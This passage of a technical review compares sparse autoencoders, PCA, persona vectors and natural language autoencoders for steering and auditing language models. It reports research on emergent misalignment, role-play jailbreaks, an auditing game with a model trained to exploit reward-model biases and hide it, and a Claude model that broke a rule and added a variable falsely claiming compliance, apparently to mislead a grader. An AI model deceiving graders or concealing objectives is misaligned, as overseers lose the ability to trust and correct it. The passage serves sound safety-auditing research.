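| Written instruction | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The selected latents score nearly three times as high as AxBench's at layer 20 and more than three times as high at layer 31. But much of this improvement came before selection, especially at layer 31. The selected average also leaves out every concept whose latent failed the test, while the other methods' averages cover all 500. This matters to a developer who needs to control one particular behaviour, because that behaviour may be among the concepts left out.

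Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, improved the labels instead. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts by topic. They looked for latents that were active on posts with a given tag but rarely on others, and kept the 50 best matches. On several of the sites, steering with these latents scored close to AxBench's result for LoRA, but still below a written instruction. Leaving out the output score made only a modest difference, so better labels alone can identify latents that steer. The test again used only concepts that had a suitable latent, and these concepts were not taken from AxBench.

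A probe, which is a direction learned from labels, can also help to choose latents. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the latents with the highest statistical scores are not the best set to choose. Latents that point in a similar direction to the probe tend to steer about equally well, which suggests using several together when a dictionary has split a concept.

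### Tracking and adjusting a model's character

Dense directions can also represent broad character traits. A *persona vector* is the difference between the mean activations of responses with and without a trait, such as a tendency to flatter. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), computing one requires only a description of the trait in ordinary language. Developers can then monitor the trait by measuring activations along the vector, or suppress it by adding a negative multiple of the vector to the activations, for example to counteract unwanted changes of character after fine-tuning.

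Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, used PCA to look for the main ways a model's character can vary. They had three open models with 27 to 70 billion parameters play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and answer the same 240 questions in each role, using five prompts per role. They averaged the activations across each role's responses and ran PCA on these averages. In all three models, the first component went from fantastical or dramatic characters to roles like reviewer and consultant. The model's normal assistant character was close to the reviewer and consultant end.

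PCA worked here because every role answered the same questions. Averaging then cancelled most of the variation in topic, which left differences in character as the largest source of variance. On ordinary chat responses, the components of this space together explain only 19% to 34% of the variance. A PCA of raw activations might well have produced a different first component.

For the rest of their experiments, Lu and her co-authors subtracted the average activation over all fully played roles from the normal assistant's average activation. They call this difference of means the *Assistant Axis*. Its cosine similarity with the first principal component is above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model, and the two directions worked equally well for steering. They recommend the difference of means because the first component may represent something else in another model.

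The axis shows when a conversation pulls the model out of character. In simulated conversations, the models stayed close to their normal position when the topic was coding or writing, but drifted away when users discussed emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. Models further from the assistant position also tended to give more harmful answers to a later question, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. Distance alone doesn't make a character harmful, though. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

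To keep the model in character, Lu and colleagues set a minimum value $\tau$ along the axis. If $v$ is the axis, scaled to unit length, the rule is

$$h\leftarrow h-v\,\min(v^Th-\tau,\,0).$$

With $\tau=5$, an activation that measures 3 along the axis gets an extra $2v$, while one that measures 7 stays the same. Unlike steering by a constant amount, the method therefore intervenes only when the model has drifted. Applying it at 8 layers of Qwen 3 32B and 16 layers of Llama 3.3 70B reduced harmful responses to role-play jailbreaks by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of ability. The researchers chose the layers and the value of $\tau$ on these same tests, so the effect could be somewhat smaller elsewhere. The jailbreaks succeeded 65% to 89% of the time without the intervention, so many still worked with it.

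### What sparse latents still add

A direction learned from labels can work well even if nobody knows what it responds to, and SAEs can help explain it. In the formula for a probe's score, each active latent contributes its coefficient $z_i$ times $w^Td_i$, so an analyst can list the largest contributions. Suppose a probe for harmful intent gives a harmless question a score of −3, measured from its baseline. If a latent for question marks contributes −2, other latents −0.5 and the SAE's error −0.5, the probe's score for this question depends mostly on punctuation. This explanation relies on the latents being labelled accurately, and it doesn't account for the part of the score that comes from the error.

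Smith and colleagues found a similar problem in their own data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts was active on question marks, and only the harmless dataset contained questions. They removed this and other formatting differences before training the probes they reported. The SAE therefore contributed to the linear probe's near-perfect score by helping them clean the training data.

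*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that a latent for full stops and other punctuation separated human from machine-written texts in one dataset with an AUROC of 0.82. The machine-written texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. In another dataset, a latent for ungrammatical text disagreed with many of the labels. A majority vote of three language models suggested that about a quarter of the labels were wrong, and on those examples the latent was considerably more accurate than logistic regression.

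Simpler methods could find both problems. When the researchers ran the logistic regression for machine-written text on 2.8 million tokens of other text, it responded most strongly to punctuation. The regression for grammar also picked out mislabelled sentences. The SAE adds a division into parts, so a list of latents can show several separate cues, while the strongest examples for a probe may show only its most obvious one. Published descriptions of the latents also save work.

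Knowing which cues a classifier relies on isn't always enough to fix it. On three of the tasks where the type of text changed, a language model ranked eight latents by relevance from their descriptions. Keeping only the top-ranked latent raised the AUROC on two of these tasks, by 0.024 and 0.052, but these gains were small compared with the drop caused by the change of text.

Marks thinks the case for latents is stronger when no available examples separate the behaviour from something correlated with it. If the training data contain only male professors and female nurses, as in SAEBench's test of spurious correlations, someone who can interpret the latents could remove the ones for gender without more labels. Marks acknowledges that deleting gendered words from the text also works well on this task, so the task is weaker evidence for latents than it first seemed. A commenter doubted that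 the situation would be common in practice, because people could put the effort of interpreting latents into collecting better examples instead.

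## Which method is better for finding unknown problems, or for claiming there are none?

An auditor who doesn't know what is wrong with a model has no labelled examples of the problem, so can't learn a direction for it. The auditor has to search through components and read them instead, which can work even if the decomposition misses a good deal. SAEs suit this task better than PCA, and researchers have used them to find unexpected causes of bad behaviour. A newer method, which describes activations in ordinary sentences, did better than SAEs in one test. But to claim that a model has no hidden problem, an auditor has to know how likely the search was to find a problem if there was one, and the success rates researchers have measured so far are far too low. PCA doesn't solve this, even though it covers the whole activation.

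### When the concept is the answer

In *Position*, Kenny Peng, Rajiv Movva and their co-authors argue that SAEs are most useful when nobody can name the relevant concept in advance. The concept may be familiar, as long as the user didn't know it was the relevant one. SAEs did well in tests where the task was to find the concept. They lost to simpler methods in tests such as AxBench and the 113 classification tasks, where researchers started with a concept and wanted a detector or a steering direction for it.

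Movva and colleagues used an SAE to look for what makes people engage with news headlines. They trained it on embeddings of whole texts, picked the latents that best predicted engagement, and had a language model describe them. Each description became a hypothesis, such as that headlines about a certain topic attract more readers. More of these hypotheses were statistically significant than those from topic models, from prompting a language model or from the raw coordinates of the embeddings, and human raters found them more helpful. The same approach showed that people whose ratings developers use to train language models often preferred toxic responses and tended to reject ones that emphasised environmental sustainability.

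An unreliable latent does less harm when it is used to suggest hypotheses than when it is used as a detector. If a latent for surprise is inactive on a third of surprising headlines, a detector built on it misses that third. A researcher who only wants a hypothesis can read the latent's description, label every headline for surprise without using the SAE, and check whether the pattern holds. This check catches wrong hypotheses, but it can't reveal a concept that has no latent in the dictionary.

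The headline study did not test PCA, but it did test raw coordinates, which are also dense. Peng, Movva and their co-authors also accept that someone who thinks steering and detection are the most important problems may remain unimpressed.

### Tracing emergent misalignment to latents

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for its cause in GPT-4o with an SAE of 2.1 million latents. They fine-tuned the model on incorrect advice about subjects like health, law and car maintenance, and then did the following:

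1. Run the original and the fine-tuned model on 44 prompts that might bring out malicious answers, and compute how much each latent's average coefficient has risen.
2. Keep the 1,000 latents with the largest increases.
3. Steer the model with each of them, and keep the ten that most strongly control misalignment.
4. Interpret these ten from the texts that activate them most.

The most effective latent seemed to represent a toxic character. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and subtracting it suppressed such answers in the fine-tuned models. The latent was active in every misaligned model that Wang and colleagues examined. In some cases it became more active before tests of the model's answers showed any misalignment, so they suggest using such latents as an early warning.

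The problem was already known here, and only its cause had to be found. Choosing the ten latents required a grader that could recognise malicious answers, and choosing the 1,000 required a second model without the problem. Later work has also used dense directions. *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* partly replicates the result on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. It takes the difference in mean activations between the models with and without the problem, which contains the whole average change, then uses an SAE to split that difference into readable parts, such as latents for villains and for gaslighting.

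A latent can change a great deal without causing the problem. Fine-tuning on bad health advice might activate latents for medical vocabulary, for example, which needn't make the model malicious. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, therefore ranked latents by their estimated effect on an answer. If $a$ is the activation, $\bar a$ its average over many prompts, $d_i$ the latent's direction and $g$ the gradient of the model's loss on the answer, the estimate is

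$$\delta_i=-(g\cdot d_i)\,\big((a-\bar a)\cdot d_i\big).$$

If the activation is 4 units above average along one latent's direction, and each unit lowers the loss by 0.1, the latent's score is 0.4. A latent that is 20 units above average but has no effect on the loss scores 0. Dupre la Tour and Mossing computed the score for a bad answer and for a good answer to the same prompt, and ranked latents by the difference. The top 100 contained more latents that could steer the model towards or away from misalignment than the 100 with the largest changes in activity.

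They applied this to two models, one that had become malicious after training on bad health advice and one that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't have. The same latent ranked first for both models. It was most active on heated political argument, and steering with it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable endorsement by 40%. This is a good example of a discovery, because nobody had set out to find a latent for provocative writing. However, the formula uses only the latents' directions and not their sparse coefficients, so it could rank principal components just as easily. The SAE's advantage is that an analyst can probably work out what the top-ranked direction means.

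Problems can also come from something missing. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that some latents related to answering questions or giving advice can restore good behaviour but have little ability to cause misalignment. They seem to protect the model, so an auditor who looks only for signs of a bad character could overlook their loss. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) starts with the 200 latents that rose most and the 200 that fell most in each domain. Researchers then chose among them by hand, giving priority to descriptions that mention themes like deception, toxic content or refusals. This selection keeps the work manageable, but it favours the kinds of problem that researchers already expect.

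### Describing an activation in words

An SAE can describe an activation only in terms of the latents it has learned. A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) replaces this fixed dictionary with sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two copies of the language model they want to study:

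- The *verbaliser* takes in a single activation, in the place where a word's embedding would normally go, and writes a description of it.
- The *reconstructor* takes in only this description and produces an activation.

If $h$ is the original activation, scaled to length 1, and $z$ is the description, training minimises

$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E\,\lVert h-\mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert_2^2,$$

where $\mathrm{AR}(z)$ is the reconstructor's output. The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, in which descriptions that lead to smaller errors earn higher rewards.

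This loss doesn't require the text to be readable, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both copies on summaries in which Claude guesses what a model would attend to in a passage. They then penalise the verbaliser for moving far from that style. The NLAs explain 30% to 40% of the variance after this first stage and 60% to 80% after full training. These figures aren't directly comparable with those for SAEs, because scaling every activation to length 1 removes the differences in length that massive activations cause.

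A reconstructor can explain much of the variance without any description of what the model has inferred. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a reconstructor for Qwen3-8B on only the last 12 tokens of the text, and it explained 64% of the variance. An NLA that takes in the activations at 12 consecutive positions explained about 80%, and its descriptions copied an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text. A standard NLA, which takes in the activation at one position, copied only 2.8, so it probably depends less on quotation.

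There is also evidence that the descriptions contain more than quotations. Bazzani and Mossing had Qwen3-8B guess the age of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. For almost every wording of the question, the model was more accurate when given descriptions of its activations than when given the text itself.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether editing a description could change what a model does. The description of Claude Opus 4.6's activation at the end of a line about grabbing a carrot indicated that the next line would end in "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", edited related words to match, converted the original and edited descriptions into activations, and added the difference to the model's activation. The model then wrote a line that rhymed with "mouse" about half the time.

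### An auditing game with a hidden objective

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues introduced an auditing game to test whether such tools can uncover a problem that the auditor doesn't know about. Researchers train a model to pursue a hidden objective, and an auditor tries to discover it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the game with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Its training data included documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 biases shared by all reward models (the models that score answers during training). Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. For instance, it put chocolate in recipes because the study claimed that reward models prefer such recipes.

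The auditor was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. To win, it had to establish that the model knew about these biases and exploited them, not just notice the chocolate. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with an NLA and no access to the training data won 12% to 15% of the time. Without an NLA they won less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools.

SAEs did not reliably help. They had latents for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. In earlier games, agents had won with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but not with one whose training data left out the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore suspect that an SAE trained on the model's data may work mainly as an elaborate search tool for incriminating documents.

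An ordinary search of the training data can also find unknown problems. Agents that could search the pretraining data often entered "reward model" and found the invented documents almost immediately, and an NLA did not help them further. Agents that could also search the data from later training did worse, because they spent most of their effort there, and an NLA raised their success rate. So an ordinary search works very well if the auditor has the right data and looks in the right part of it. An NLA is more useful when the data are unavailable or when no particular document is responsible.

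The NLA's two halves started as copies of the model with the hidden objective, so their weights already contained knowledge of the fictional study. This important advantage isn't unfair, since auditors of a real model would start the same way, but some of the NLA's text may come from knowledge in the weights rather than from the activation.

The choice of layer also mattered. The successful NLA used a layer just before the middle of the model. Descriptions from a layer two thirds of the way through often mentioned individual biases but did not mention reward models. An auditor who used only the later layer could easily have missed the objective.

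*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) also uses a comparison model, as the work on emergent misalignment did. It studies models trained to conceal a secret word. The researchers gave an NLA the difference between each model's activations and the original model's, and the NLA's descriptions revealed the word for most of the models.

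### Audits before release

Anthropic has used NLAs to audit several Claude models before release. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the model answered in Russian, and the NLA descriptions referred to Russian before "vodka", the most obvious cue, appeared in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and they later found such examples. It would have been hard to guess this cause and train a detector for it beforehand.

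In another case, Claude Mythos Preview had instructions not to use macros in a program. It used one anyway and added a variable stating that it had not. The NLA's text described the variable as a way to mislead a grader, although the model's output never mentioned a grader. Bazzani and Mossing report that researchers also used NLAs during the training of Claude Opus 4.8, and found cases where the model appeared to reason about a grader without saying so.

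NLAs can also indicate when a model recognises a test. Anthropic found such signs on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. The rate tended to fall when researchers made test prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that this doesn't establish that the model believes it is in a test, because an activation that only reflects how artificial a prompt is would produce the same pattern.

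An NLA writes hundreds of tokens for each activation, so covering a transcript of more than about 10,000 tokens is impractical. Auditors of longer transcripts have to sample activations, and can miss things. In a test of whether Opus 4.6 would resort to blackmail, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked 50 random tokens per response. They found signs of suspicion less often with the NLA than by reading the responses, where the model sometimes stated its suspicion openly. Even tokens right next to such a statement had NLA descriptions that didn't mention the suspicion.

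### How much of the text is invented?

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) shows how an NLA can invent details. In one example, the source text says that Jonn Hart is the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell, but an NLA's description of the activation gave his full name as Kristopher Ellis, and later as Tracy Ellzell. Lek, Xia and colleagues checked the claims made by four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models and found that between 76% and 93% were unsupported or contradicted by the source text.

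Lek and colleagues also trained new NLAs on three models and found that as reconstruction improved, the descriptions became more informative but a larger share of their claims were unsupported. Both can happen together because a false detail can still help the reconstructor. The wrong names, for example, still indicate that the passage is about someone's real name.

Claims about general themes are more reliable than claims about specifics. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that for Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about themes were plausible, compared with 28% of claims about named entities and 24% about details. Anthropic's researchers read the descriptions mainly for themes, give more weight to claims that recur at several positions, and look for other evidence before relying on a claim.

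The same study tested whether accurate reconstruction requires true descriptions. The researchers prepared one NLA with deliberately false summaries instead of Claude's usual guesses. After full training, it explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for a normally prepared NLA, yet 99.3% of its claims were implausible. One possible reason is that its descriptions still quoted the last token correctly, which greatly affects reconstruction. The false claims may also have varied with the text in ways that the reconstructor could learn.

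Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication*, proves that no reconstruction score can rule this problem out. Suppose the verbaliser swaps the words "rewarded" and "penalised" in every description, and the reconstructor swaps them back. The reconstructed activations are the same as before, but a human reader gets the opposite meaning.

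He also tested whether descriptions help a language model pick the true summary of a conversation from closely matched false ones. A score of 0% means the evidence was no help, and 100% means a perfect ranking. The language model scored 92% to 100% with the full transcript, but with NLA descriptions it scored 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B.

Another of his tests is more troubling for anyone claiming that a problem is absent. Some prompts contained a hint that changed the model's answer. A linear probe could detect the hint's influence in the activations, but the NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint.

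### What a clean search is worth

Suppose there is a probability $p$ that a model has some harmful feature, and a search would find it with probability $d$ if it exists. If the search never raises a false alarm, the probability that the feature exists after a search has found nothing is

$$P(\text{feature}\mid\text{nothing found})=\frac{p\,(1-d)}{1-p\,d}.$$

The table applies this to 1,000 models, of which 100 have the feature, so $p$ is 10%:

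| Detection rate $d$ | Harmful models found | Harmful models missed | Models with a clean result | Probability of harm after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 9 | 91 | 991 | 9.2% |
| 0.43 | 43 | 57 | 957 | 6.0% |
| 0.90 | 90 | 10 | 910 | 1.1% |

The two lower rates are the shares of true features that Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs recovered from artificial data. Detection rates in a language model could be quite different. The 0.90 rate is an optimistic assumption. Lowering the probability from 10% to below 1% requires a detection rate of at least 0.91.

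The auditing game gives a measured detection rate for one kind of problem. If an agent with an NLA finds a hidden objective 15% of the time, one unsuccessful audit lowers the probability that the model has one from 10% to 8.6%. Ten independent audits would find a hidden objective at least once 80% of the time, and if all ten found nothing, the probability would fall to 2.1%. But audits with the same tool are unlikely to be independent. If an NLA reads a layer where the relevant information never reaches the text, repeating the audit won't help. Training more SAEs may not help much either if they all tend to miss rare features.

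### Why explained variance can't replace the detection rate

The SAEs with the two lower rates explained about the same share of the variance, so an auditor who knew only that share couldn't tell whether the probability of a problem after a clean search was 9.2% or 6.0%.

Very high explained variance doesn't settle the matter either, because a rare feature contributes very little to the total. Suppose a harmful feature is active on one token in 100,000, and when it is active, its squared length equals a tenth of the total variance. Its share of the variance is about

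$$0.00001\times0.1=0.000001.$$

A decomposition could therefore explain 99.9999% of the variance and miss the feature completely. A backdoor that responds only to a secret phrase might be even rarer.

Better reconstruction can also come with worse detection. As Bazzani and Mossing trained their NLAs for longer, the explained variance kept improving, but the descriptions at first became better, then worse, at revealing how the model had solved a maths problem and which period a book came from. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that longer training may replace details useful to an auditor with details more useful for reconstruction.

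The detection rate depends on three conditions. The decomposition has to contain the feature, the auditor's prompts have to activate it, and the auditor has to recognise it. If $c$, $a$ and $r$ are the probabilities of each condition given the ones before it, then

$$d=c\,a\,r.$$

PCA with all its components has $c=1$, but its $r$ may be very low. Suppose the prompts activate the feature 80% of the time, and the auditor would recognise the right SAE latent 80% of the time but would recognise the feature among the principal components only 5% of the time. If the SAE has $c=0.43$, the detection rate is 0.28 with the SAE and 0.04 with PCA. After a clean search, the probability of harm is 7.5% with the SAE and 9.6% with PCA. The recognition rates are invented, but they show that a clean search of a complete decomposition can be weaker evidence that there is no problem.

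A low recognition rate for PCA is plausible because a feature can be spread thinly over many components. Suppose an activation has 2,304 dimensions, background variation has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and the harmful feature adds 10 along its own direction. If that direction overlaps equally with every principal component, the feature changes each coefficient by only

$$\frac{10}{\sqrt{2304}}\approx0.21.$$

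No single coefficient looks unusual, even though the feature would be obvious if you measured along the right direction. A linear probe could find that direction, but only with labelled examples of the problem.

Auditors can estimate the detection rate by planting problems in test models and counting how many they find, as in the auditing game. If they found all 32 planted problems, they could be 95% confident that the rate was at least 0.91, because a lower rate would produce a perfect result less than 5% of the time. This estimate would hold only for problems similar to the planted ones, and a problem that arose by accident in training might be much harder to recognise.
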